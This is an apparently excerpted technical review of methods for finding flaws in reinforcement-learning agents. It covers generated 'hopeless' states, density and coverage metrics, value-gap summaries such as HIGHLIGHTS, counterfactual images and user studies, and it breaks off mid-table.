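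Theis and colleagues suggest using a distance closer to human perception and showing several neighbours instead of one. They also note that a model may be able to produce only a small fraction of all plausible images without copying any of them. No such distance would reveal this, because each image would look new.

### Measuring what a generator leaves out

The generator will probably miss some situations, because it has no examples of places the agent never reaches. It may also handle rare situations poorly. A situation that takes up a thousandth of the agent's play appears in about ten of the 10,000 training frames, so drawing it badly barely affects the average training error. Good images can hide these gaps. Rupprecht and colleagues note that their method gives reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which their agent learned no meaningful policy. That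 agent probably saw little beyond the opening room, and sharp images of that room don't show whether the generator can draw the others.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed separate measures for the quality and variety of generated samples. They first convert each image into a list of features, because pixel distances are misleading, and then draw a ball around each real sample that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. *Coverage*, the measure of variety, is the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample. *Density*, the measure of quality, is the average number of balls that a generated sample falls into, divided by k. If the generated and real samples follow the same distribution, the expected density is 1, and the expected coverage is about 0.97 for k = 5 and large sets of equal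 size. Density can exceed 1 when a generator concentrates on the regions where real samples are most crowded.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied both measures to a newer type of generator. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sample remains. Theirs generates sequences of sensor errors instead of images. A simulated car crosses a four-way junction, using a noisy sensor to observe the position and speed of an approaching vehicle. The researchers run each generated sequence in the simulator and record whether the vehicles collide.

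To find out what real failures look like, they spent three weeks running about 771 million simulations with random sensor errors, which produced 5,020 collisions. They then compared the diffusion model with the *cross-entropy method*, an older technique that searches for failures by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to them. In the table, the failure rate is the share of generated sequences that cause a collision, and each pair of figures lists the diffusion model's first.

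| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.34% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| North | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

The southern case shows the largest gain. Random errors cause a collision there about 1.5 times in a million, and the diffusion model's rate is roughly 147,000 times higher. The cross-entropy method finds no collisions there. In the northern case, the cross-entropy method produces collisions almost three times as often as the diffusion model, but they resemble only about half of the known ones. Counting collisions alone would therefore favor the cross-entropy method, even though it finds less variety. The diffusion model's variety is weakest in the western case, where more than half of the known collisions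 have no generated counterpart nearby.

Density in this study tests whether the generated collisions resemble those that random errors cause, which is one form of faithfulness. The study uses no images, so density does not test how the driving policy perceives them. Coverage tests variety, which the 2019 experiments did not measure. Neither tests novelty, because a generator that copied the reference collisions would score well on both. Copying is not a concern here, because the diffusion model trained only on its own simulated samples. The study doesn't need a test of possibility, because every collision took place in the simulator, though some of the sensor errors behind them may be very unlikely.

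A tester could measure an Atari generator's coverage against held-out recorded frames. That would reveal situations the generator drops, but not places the agent never goes, because the held-out frames would lack them too. Frames from human players or other agents would help. Density is less suitable for judging the results of a search, because samples score higher in crowded regions, while a search for hopeless states is meant to find unusual ones. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing failures with failures.

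The absolute values also need caution. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), Salvy, Talbot and Thirion give an example with k = 2 and three generated samples. Two samples fall into three balls each and score 1.5, while the third is far from any real sample and scores 0. The average is a perfect 1, even though one sample in three is bad. Their corrected version limits each sample's contribution to 1, which lowers the result to 2/3. In *Position* (2025), Räisä and colleagues ran simple sanity checks on the existing measures of quality and variety, and every measure failed many of them. Wherever both of Wang's methods produced failures, the same method did better on both density and coverage. That comparison is therefore more trustworthy than any single value in the table.

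*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that generates states unlike those the policy met in training, but within a region of the encoded space defined by two mathematical safety boundaries. The paper reports tighter bounds on how often the policy violates its safety constraints. However, a state's position in the encoded space does not by itself show that the environment can produce that state.

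### Whether the game could get there

A decoder learns what game screens look like without learning the rules that produce them. For example, a picture of a chessboard could show all eight white pawns on their starting squares and a white bishop in the middle of the board. Every piece is drawn correctly, but the position is impossible because the bishop could not have got past its own pawns. Changing that one small piece to a knight, which can jump over pawns, would make the position possible.

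The penalty that keeps a search near typical frames makes broken images less common, but it doesn't check whether a state follows the game's rules. Generators can also make cruder errors, such as the Ms. Pac-Man scene without Ms. Pac-Man. A convincing appearance doesn't show that a state is possible either. The impossible chess position would meet the standard in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, which aims for states that "appear as if they are generated by the Atari game".

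The frames within a state also have to agree with each other, because an agent that receives several frames at once infers speed from the differences between them. Suppose a car receives ten images a second and the generator draws a lorry one metre too close in the latest image. The lorry then appears to approach 36 km/h faster than it really is. The decoder produces all the frames of a state together and has learned from real sequences, which should keep them roughly consistent, but the training of Rupprecht's generator has no separate term for consistent motion. A search for hopeless states might even favour inconsistent frames, if a sudden jump towards the car is the easiest way to lower the agent's ratings. For one of the driving experiments, the published pictures show only the first of the eight frames in each state, so readers cannot check the motion.

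Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, formally define which states are possible. They use a diffusion model to change what an agent observes, and need the changed images to pass for real ones. They call a state *valid* if at least one policy can reach it from the environment's usual starting states. Because guaranteeing validity is impractical with limited data, they aim instead for *realistic* states, which lie within a set distance of some valid state.

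Even that distance is hard to compute, because nobody has a list of all valid states. The researchers estimate it with a separate autoencoder trained only on ordinary frames. It should reconstruct familiar images well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unrealistic image. To check motion, they measure how much brightness would have to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. They also compare each changed image with the true frame for that moment, but a state generated from a random start has no true frame.

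These measures test only indirectly whether a state is possible. In the Atari game Freeway, the diffusion model's images had an average restoration error of about 1.0, while real frames with every pixel altered by at most one brightness level in 255 had an error of about 3.5. By this measure, invented scenes were more realistic than real ones with invisible noise. One reason is that Sun and colleagues steer their generator towards a low restoration error, so it is not an independent check. Their motion measure also barely distinguished a version that can make objects vanish abruptly from one designed to keep successive images consistent.

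A tester who can run the environment can confirm that a state is possible by reaching it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for states in which an agent would choose a different action by trying sequences of actions from a real state, so every state they find is reachable and comes with a route. They point out that two states with similar features can be many actions apart, or that there may be no route between them. However, they tested the method in two small grid worlds. A game with 18 actions has about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten actions, so even a search that tries only promising ones can cover very little. The method also prefers routes that the agent is likely to take, which biases the search towards familiar states.

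*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a similar check on whole generated environments for navigation agents. The policy runs five times in each candidate environment, and the researchers keep those in which it succeeds two or three times. A single success proves that an environment can be solved. The filter suits the researchers' purpose of finding useful training material, but a tester who discards every environment in which the policy fails all five times may lose the policy's worst failures along with any impossible environments.

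## Flaws found by looking at generated states

Rupprecht and colleagues had access to the games and the driving simulator, so they could check their interpretation of a generated image by running the agent. They report three flaws: a submarine that runs out of air, a car that brakes on an empty road, and a car that doesn't treat people in its path as a danger. They ran the agent to check the submarine and pedestrian flaws, but report no such check for the braking.

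### A submarine that runs out of air

In Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen runs down and the player has to surface to refill it. For each action, the researchers searched for states where the agent gives that action a high Q-value. Many of the resulting images showed a low oxygen meter, and they did so for every action, not only for moving up. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched several *rollouts*, runs of the agent in the real game, and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

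A single-action search does not compare actions, so these images do not show whether the agent would choose a wrong one. They can still show whether its values depend on oxygen. Suppose an agent has learned that it needs oxygen, and values moving up and firing at 6 each when the tank is full. When the tank is almost empty, it values moving up at 5 and firing at 1. A search for states where the agent gives firing a high value would then produce full tanks. If the search keeps producing empty tanks, the agent's value for firing probably does not fall much as the oxygen runs out.

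With the same numbers, a search for a high value on "up" would also end with a full tank, because 6 is more than 5. The researchers' argument implies that low oxygen should appear only for "up", but a single-action search need not produce that pattern, even for an agent that plays well. A search for a large difference between "up" and "fire" would produce it, because the difference is 4 with an empty tank and 0 with a full one.

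How often low oxygen appears in the search results also depends on the recording. If the agent often suffocates, the generator learns from many frames with a low meter. If 40 per cent of the recorded frames and 40 per cent of the search results show low oxygen, the agent's values probably don't depend on the meter. If only 10 per cent of the results do, the agent has learned something about it, although a viewer would still see low meters in most large batches. Rupprecht and colleagues give neither percentage.

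The discount factor is another possible explanation. At 0.95, a reward that the agent loses 60 decisions from now counts for less than 5 per cent of its value. If the agent decides on every fourth frame, 60 decisions take four seconds. The agent might therefore read the meter correctly and still rate firing highly, because suffocation is too far off to matter. A higher discount factor would then help more than further training. The images with a very low meter are evidence against this explanation, because suffocation would be close in them.

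The researchers call "up" the only sensible action when oxygen is low, but Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that a submarine loses a life if it surfaces without a rescued diver. They recorded 120,000 game states from another deep Q-network playing Seaquest and mapped them by the activity in the network's last hidden layer. That agent's value estimates closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. When its air ran low, it rose almost to the surface and kept shooting, because it had learned not to surface fully without a diver. But it had not learned that it should collect divers. It sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies, and it never collected more than two.

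An agent like that could also die mostly from suffocation, though the behaviour it lacks is collecting divers, not surfacing. Rupprecht and colleagues' rollouts do not distinguish between these explanations. They could have counted how many of the suffocated submarines had a diver on board, or shortened the oxygen meter in a recorded frame and checked whether the Q-values changed. The rollouts confirm that the agent handles oxygen badly, but without counts a reader can't tell whether suffocation caused 60% or 95% of the deaths.

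### Braking on an empty road

The first driving agent was an A2C agent, a type of actor-critic. It learned to drive fast without swerving and to avoid pedestrians. Each state covered eight moments, each with a greyscale image, a depth map and a *segmentation* (an image that colours every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to).

Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states that favour braking and published three random results. Moving cars and people were most prominent in this search, as one would hope. But one of the three pictures showed an empty road, which the researchers interpreted as a case of unnecessary braking, a problem they describe as well known in automated driving.

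They may be right, but the picture shows only the segmentation for the first of the eight moments, and a person could step into the road in a later one. The agent could also be reacting to a smudge that the generator put in the depth map. If the search raised the raw score for braking without comparing it with the scores for other actions, the agent might still prefer to keep driving in that state.

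A tester with a simulator can settle this by driving the agent along empty roads and counting how often it brakes. The single picture gives almost no information about frequency, because one result in three is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of about 1 to 91 per cent of all search results. Even an exact share would describe only the search results, and such states might be extremely rare in ordinary driving.

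### A danger missing from sixteen images

For the pedestrian test, the researchers introduced the flaw deliberately. They trained an agent in a simulated town where people cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming. They chose these conditions to resemble data from real roads, where people seldom run in front of cars. The agent received four segmentation frames at a time.

They then searched for hopeless states and published 16 of the resulting images. These contained other cars, red lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians. When they moved it to a town where people cross while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

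A single image is enough to establish the braking flaw if the state is possible and the agent really would brake, because the image shows a situation paired with an unsuitable action. The pedestrian finding needs more than one image because it rests on the absence of an expected danger. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the danger would have appeared if the agent had been aware of it.

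Suppose 20 per cent of the hopeless states generated for an aware agent would show an imminent collision with a person. The probability that 16 independent samples contain none is then 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03. The 20 per cent figure is invented, because nobody measured the real one.

| Share of an aware agent's samples that show the danger | Probability that 16 samples all miss it | Samples needed to bring that probability below 5% |
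|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 299 |

If an unaware agent never shows the danger, it is about 36 times as likely as an aware one to produce the 16 images in the first row, but only 2.3 times as likely in the second. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. If most searches converge on red lights, 16 images may give no more evidence than four or five independent ones. Wang and colleagues drew more than 1,000 samples per scenario when they generated failures of a simulated car at a junction. They say that a generator can't capture the range of real failures if it concentrates on the few most likely kinds.

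A larger sample would not help if the generator were unable to produce an image of an imminent collision. The generator is trained on the agent's own driving, and the pedestrians in the town are careful, so they hardly ever stand in front of a moving car. The training data may not include a single imminent collision. In that case, the 16 images would not show one even if the agent understood pedestrians perfectly, and we could learn nothing about the agent from them.

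As a control, a tester could run the same search on an agent trained among distracted pedestrians. If that agent's hopeless states showed imminent collisions, their absence from the first agent's states would be stronger evidence of a flaw. Both generators would need to be trained on the same pool of frames, including frames with people directly ahead, and the tester would check that both can restore those frames. Otherwise, only the second agent's generator would have learned from frames in which people step in front of the car, and the two sets of images could differ even if both agents rated pedestrians the same way. A simpler test, which needs no generator, is to put a person in the road in the simulator and compare the critic's value with its value for the same road without the person.

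The collisions in the run among distracted pedestrians fit the researchers' conclusion, but some may have been unavoidable. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about 14 metres to stop. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, a car that can only brake will hit them, whatever its agent has learned. This run needs a comparison too, because the researchers do not report how many people the car hit, or how many an agent trained in that town would have hit.

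The researchers also knew which danger to look for. A tester who didn't would have to notice everything missing from the 16 images, including people in the car's path, cyclists, animals and roadworks. The tester could list the expected dangers before looking at the images, then use the simulator to test each one that the images lack.

### Plausible pictures from an agent that learned little

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had learned no meaningful policy, but a search for hopeless states still produced reasonable-looking images. Rupprecht and colleagues present this as a strength of the method. It is a strength of the generator, which can learn even from the frames of an agent that plays badly.

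Generated images can mislead when the agent almost never receives a reward. Such an agent has little reason to rate one state above another, so its Q-values may all lie close to zero. The search then has hardly any gradient to follow and ends near where it started, at a typical frame. The image may seem to show a room the agent judges dangerous, but it may be close to a random sample from the generator. To tell the difference, a tester could publish the agent's rating of each image along with its ratings of random samples. If random samples score between 0 and 0.02 and the "hopeless" state scores −0.01, the label means very little.

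*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treated image quality as evidence about agents' internal representations. The study trained a separate variational autoencoder on the observations collected by each of five agents. It inferred that an agent had strong representations if the reconstructed frames were sharp, and weak ones if they were blurred, as they were for a deep Q-network. But an autoencoder trained only on an agent's observations contains nothing from inside the agent, and the sharpness of its output depends largely on how varied those observations are. Frames from an agent that stood still in one room would be much easier to reconstruct than frames from an agent that explored the whole game.

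### Sixteen images or 10,000 frames

The 10,000 training frames can be watched as a video in about 11 minutes at most, while training the generator takes about four hours. A handful of generated samples is surely easier to review than 10,000 separate frames, but Rupprecht and colleagues report no timed comparison.

Rollouts are an even stronger alternative to generated states. The researchers watched several games and saw that the submarine suffocates, which they could have done without generating any states. The generated images may have helped them know what to watch for, but suffocation was the main cause of death, so an attentive viewer would probably have noticed it anyway.

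A tester can also run all 10,000 recorded frames through the agent once and keep the 16 it rates lowest. This set is equally small, and every state in it really occurred. The generator is worth using only if it adds something to this set, such as a combination of circumstances that the recording lacks. Finding the three flaws did not clearly depend on such an addition. The recording of a submarine that keeps running out of oxygen contains frames with a low oxygen meter, and a driving agent encounters many empty roads. The pedestrian finding relied on a scene that the generator did not produce.

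### Value jumps and an edited network

Researchers have also found flaws by tracking an agent's value estimates during real play. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examined an actor-critic agent that fails about 1 in 200 CoinRun levels. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin at the end of the level, so the critic's value is roughly its estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level.

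The researchers looked for moments when things turned out much better or worse than the agent had predicted, and calculated which parts of the image had raised or lowered the value. At one point the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw obstacle. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

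These explanations depend on the claim that one feature inside the network detects buzzsaws. To test this claim, the researchers removed that feature from the network's calculations and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. They did the same for a feature that seemed to detect enemies moving left. In a further test, they made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

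| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures barely changed. The rise for enemies moving right in the third row is not surprising, since enemies can turn round. The result is stronger evidence than the Seaquest rollouts, because the experiment produced the specific change that the researchers' interpretation predicted. But removing the feature caused only about 39 per cent as many extra failures as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network has other ways of detecting them. The experiment also tests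 the feature's general effect, not the explanation of each momentary jump, and the researchers picked the published examples by hand.

In the same article, the shape of the value curve exposed a larger flaw. The researchers trained another agent on only 100 fixed levels. Its value rose smoothly as it moved through a level, whatever was on the screen, which suggested that it had memorised how many steps remained. Tests on new levels support this reading. Across two training runs, such agents completed more than 99.9 per cent of their training levels, but only 62 and 64 per cent of unseen ones. The flaw showed in how the value changed over time, which single images would have missed. A search for high-value states would probably have produced sensible-looking images from the end of familiar levels.

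### Preference gaps in a climate model

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) used an agent's preferences to investigate a failure they already knew about. Their simulation reduces the world to excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each year, every agent can halve its economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both, or do neither. An episode succeeds if the simulation reaches a sustainable state with no excess carbon.

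When agents shared the goal of staying away from dangerous limits, they succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes. When one of two agents was rewarded only for economic output, the success rate fell to 7 per cent. To understand the failures, the researchers plotted 1,000 trajectories and coloured each point by the gap between the policy's highest raw score and its average score over all four actions. Huang and colleagues proposed this kind of measure for critical states. The plot shows the whole range of preferences in states that actually occurred, rather than in a handful of extreme states.

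In the mixed pair, the agent that tried to respect the limits had much larger gaps on the few trajectories that succeeded than on those that failed. However, a small gap, which indicates a weak preference, doesn't identify a failure. In the cooperative pair, one agent's gap shrank towards the end of its runs, although it kept choosing the same action and the pair usually succeeded. These gaps compare action scores, not expected returns.

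Rudd-Jones and colleagues found the failure by counting outcomes. They compare the plots to summary statistics and question whether such plots make the model any more explainable. The text describes only one or two successful trajectories in the plot for the mixed pair, whereas 7 per cent of 1,000 would be 70. Many may overlap, but a viewer still couldn't work out the success rate from the plot. It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the agent, because the study does not establish how often the best possible policy would succeed with a partner that pursues only output.

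### The search for repeats on newer agents

Five searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats the 2019 method on a newer agent. The searches did not cover a citation index, so such a study may exist. The most similar studies either explain single decisions or test something other than an agent's values.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates a state that could have come before the current one and in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In an experiment, these states helped people find what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes related methods, including one that varies the agent's past actions to find how the outcome could have been different. These methods start from a decision someone already wants explained,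 whereas the 2019 search is meant to find situations nobody has thought to ask about.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) comes closer to that purpose. It tests *world models*, learned models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It searches through starting states and opening sequences of actions that the environment allows, looking for reproducible and persistent prediction errors. This avoids the problem of impossible images, but it finds errors in predictions, not in an agent's ratings. Across five settings, a search that treats different types of input separately seemed most useful when the inputs had distinct meanings and affected one another. Standard search methods were competitive in simpler settings.

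## Studies of whether people can spot a bad policy from selected states

Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted their generated images themselves and reported no study with other viewers. The best evidence on whether people can judge a policy from a few states comes from experiments with similar displays. Some used moments from recorded play, one used scenes the researchers made by hand, and others used recorded moments altered by a generator. None used states that a search had produced from a random starting point, so their results apply to Rupprecht and colleagues' 2019 method only by analogy.

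The most closely related work is by Huang and colleagues. Saulières groups it with the 2019 preprint, among eight works that summarise a policy through critical states.

### Two measures and ten states

Huang's group assumed that a passenger or supervisor needs to see what a policy does only where the choice of action matters. Their first measure uses the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities, which is a measure of how evenly they are spread:

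H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. A state counts as critical if the entropy is below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

The car in the earlier example keeps its speed with a probability of 90 per cent, brakes with 8 per cent and steers with 2 per cent, which gives an entropy of about 0.38. If all three actions were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first state, whose entropy is below it, is critical.

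The second measure compares the best Q-value with the average over all |A| actions:

max Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a) > t

The left side is the return the agent expects to lose by acting at random for one step. In the traffic scene with Q-values of 2, 1 and −3, the average is 0 and the score is 2. The open road scores 0.1. Huang and colleagues used this second measure for their driving policies because they had found entropy less reliable. They divided the policies' continuous range of steering angles into 200 actions to calculate the average.

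Consecutive moments of a drive look alike, so the ten highest scores might all come from one near-collision. To avoid this, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10 per cent of states with the highest scores. They then used k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort these 1,000 states into ten groups with similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. Viewers saw the most critical state from each group.

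This procedure always produces ten states, even for a policy whose Q-values hardly differ anywhere. A group with low scores may then contribute a state that viewers mistake for an error in the policy. Every group, large or small, contributes one state, so viewers can't tell how common each situation is.

### Wrong actions and missing states in Pong

A set of critical states can reveal three kinds of error: the policy takes the wrong action in a critical state, it treats an unimportant state as critical, or it fails to treat a critical state as critical. Huang and colleagues assembled sets of Pong scenes by hand, with at most one error per set, to compare how people react to each kind. They recruited 72 people online for six conditions, or about 12 per condition. Four conditions used a set with an error, and one used a correct set. Two of the four sets with errors included unimportant states,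 which were more obviously unimportant in one set than in the other. In the last condition, people saw no scenes and read only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time.

Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They then looked at six scenes and chose the ones in which they would take control. In two of the six, the ball had almost reached the paddle, and participants agreed that only these two were critical.

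People who saw the policy take a wrong action gave significantly worse ratings on all three questions than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 studies). But ratings did not fall significantly when the set included an unimportant state or lacked a critical one. In the two critical scenes, people who had seen either of these errors took control somewhat more often than those who had seen the correct set, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also took control, although they had just seen the policy act correctly in similar scenes.

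The set with the missing state contained only one image, in which the policy acted correctly. To notice the error, a viewer had to think of a ball arriving from above and realise that the policy might not treat it as critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a considerable burden on the viewer. They also suggest that people may have given the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

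With 12 people per condition, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a missing state has a moderate effect on trust, but it does suggest that people notice an absence less readily than a visible mistake. This is a problem for generated states, because a missing behaviour often shows up as a missing state. For example, none of the 16 hopeless states showed the car about to hit a pedestrian.

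### Taking the wheel from a worse driver

The second experiment used states from recorded runs of two driving policies. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and the worse one for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar: the better policy crashed once per 700 time steps and the worse one once per 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer. However, the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled.

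Huang and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw randomly chosen states, and the third watched a one-minute recording of each policy. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy in nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical.

In the critical scenes, people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups distinguished significantly between the policies, and the difference among the three groups was significant (p = 0.005). People who had seen critical states also mostly gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was significant only for a question about whether they agreed with the policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

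Participants who saw the critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy than those who saw random states or a recording, even though they were better at telling the policies apart. Intervening less often with the worse policy is an improvement only if they would still take control where it fails. The main test doesn't show whether they would, because it pools all seven critical scenes, including two that the worse policy can't handle.

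The result also comes from a single pair of policies. Two of the worse policy's ten critical states were not really critical, which gave viewers a clue. A similar clue had not significantly lowered viewers' ratings in Pong, but viewers in the driving study could compare each policy's ten states with the other's. A bad policy whose critical states all look reasonable would be a harder test.

### Clips with the widest gap in value

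Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested a measure that is closer to the 2019 search for clear-cut states. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

which is the gap that the target T± approximates. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for the widest gaps in recorded play. In the experiments, it watched an agent play 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one.

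The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play for them. They earned a bonus for each correct choice. For comparison, they also chose between agents from five random clips or the first five clips of play.

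The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60 per cent of people chose correctly from random clips, the second ratio would mean that 78 per cent chose correctly from HIGHLIGHTS. Watching the beginning of play was especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Viewers often commented that the best agent took risks, and Amir and Amir suspect that it did so mainly early in the game. A viewer who watches an agent from the start until time runs out could be misled in the same way.

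HIGHLIGHTS can fill a summary with near-identical moments. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, were about four times as high with this variant as with the original. Many participants explained that they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent or the stronger one eat ghosts, which are visible events like the wrong action in Pong. If everyone saw the same summary of each agent, as they seem to have, much of the gain for this pair might come from a single lucky clip.

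Participants could not reliably tell when they were judging well. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS led to significantly better choices than random clips for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training, but participants felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that a short summary may seem sufficient because viewers don't know what it leaves out.

They also point out that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important, since the algorithm relies on the agent's own Q-values. A good summary can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So*, a 2021 paper on comparing agents, notes that two agents of very different overall ability may look alike in their HIGHLIGHTS summaries, because both act sensibly in the states their Q-values mark as most important.

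A missing behaviour is easier to notice when the viewer is choosing between two agents. If one summary shows Ms. Pac-Man hunting ghosts and the other does not, the viewer has reason to question the second agent. A tester who looks at generated states from a single agent has no such comparison. HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline for newer displays, including in a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which works towards summarising policies in text.

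### Altering a scene to find what an agent ignores

A *counterfactual state* is an altered state in which the agent would choose a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues tested images of such states on people in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*.

The generator receives a short description of the scene and the agent's action probabilities. Training removes information that reveals the agent's choice from the description, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities. When the researchers change the probabilities, the generator redraws the parts of the scene connected with the choice and should leave the rest unchanged.

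The researchers first asked 30 people to rate how real images of the game Space Invaders looked, on a scale from 1 to 6. Real game images averaged 4.97, generated counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a simplified generator 1.93. The paper reports that the difference between the real images and the counterfactual states is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two look equally real.

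For the main experiment, the researchers trained a normal agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two scored almost equally well, and the researchers had rejected other flaws that people could easily spot by watching. Sixty people watched a video of each agent playing a game and guessed which agent was flawed. They then looked at ten altered scenes per agent, each next to its original and an image highlighting the changes, and ticked which of the aliens, bullets, ship and barriers the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their answers and guessed again.

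Half of the participants saw generated alterations. For each original frame, the other half saw the most similar real frame from a recording in which the agent had chosen a different action.

| Images | Found the flawed agent from video | Found it after the images | Named the exact flaw after the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Recorded | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

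Nobody in either group had named the flaw after watching the videos. Someone who guessed both the agent and the object at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, which is not far below the 17 per cent in the group with recorded frames. That group's drop from 19 to 14 could be chance (p = 0.14). (Another passage in the paper claims that the recorded frames significantly improved identification, which contradicts these counts.)

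This is the strongest evidence in favour of generated images over recorded ones. Even among 25 million recorded frames, the nearest match was often very different from the original, sometimes with many aliens added or removed. It could also show the ship in a different position, which would hide the flaw. The generated images for the flawed agent always kept the ship in the same place, because the ship's position did not affect the agent's actions.

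Viewers therefore had to notice that something was missing to find the flaw, and 60 per cent still found it. Unlike the Pong participants, they had a checklist that named the ship as a possibility and a chart that turned twenty separate impressions into a count. They said the chart strongly influenced their decision.

Olson and colleagues also trained the flawed agent's generator with a different setting to make its changes easier to see. This probably made the motionless ship more noticeable, so the effect might have been smaller without the adjustment.

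### Better understanding, but no better choices

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) compared this generator with a simpler one of their own. They sorted recorded frames by the action the agent chose and trained their generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, as similar programs turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. They trained it to produce images that looked like the game, that a second network assigned to the intended action, and that the generator could turn back into the original frame.

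They then gave the altered images to the agents to check whether the agents chose the intended action. Across three Ms. Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, the new generator's images led to the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the older generator's. The test may be somewhat harsh, because an agent takes in four consecutive frames and the researchers gave it four copies of one image, which show no motion.

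Even so, Huber's group tested the same two agents used in the Space Invaders experiment and found that fewer than one in five of the older generator's altered images made the agents take the intended action. Most such images were therefore wrong about what an agent would do in a single decision. They could still expose the flaw in the experiment because viewers only needed to notice which object never changed.

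For their own user study, the researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third for every step in which no ghost caught it. Participants saw five recorded states per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and had to identify the object that mattered most to the agent. A control group saw only these states, while the other groups could also move a slider to turn each state into its altered version.

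| What participants saw | People | Average score out of 3 | Altered images with the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded states only | 30 | 0.80 | – |
| With the older generator's alterations | 28 | 1.18 | 20–28% |
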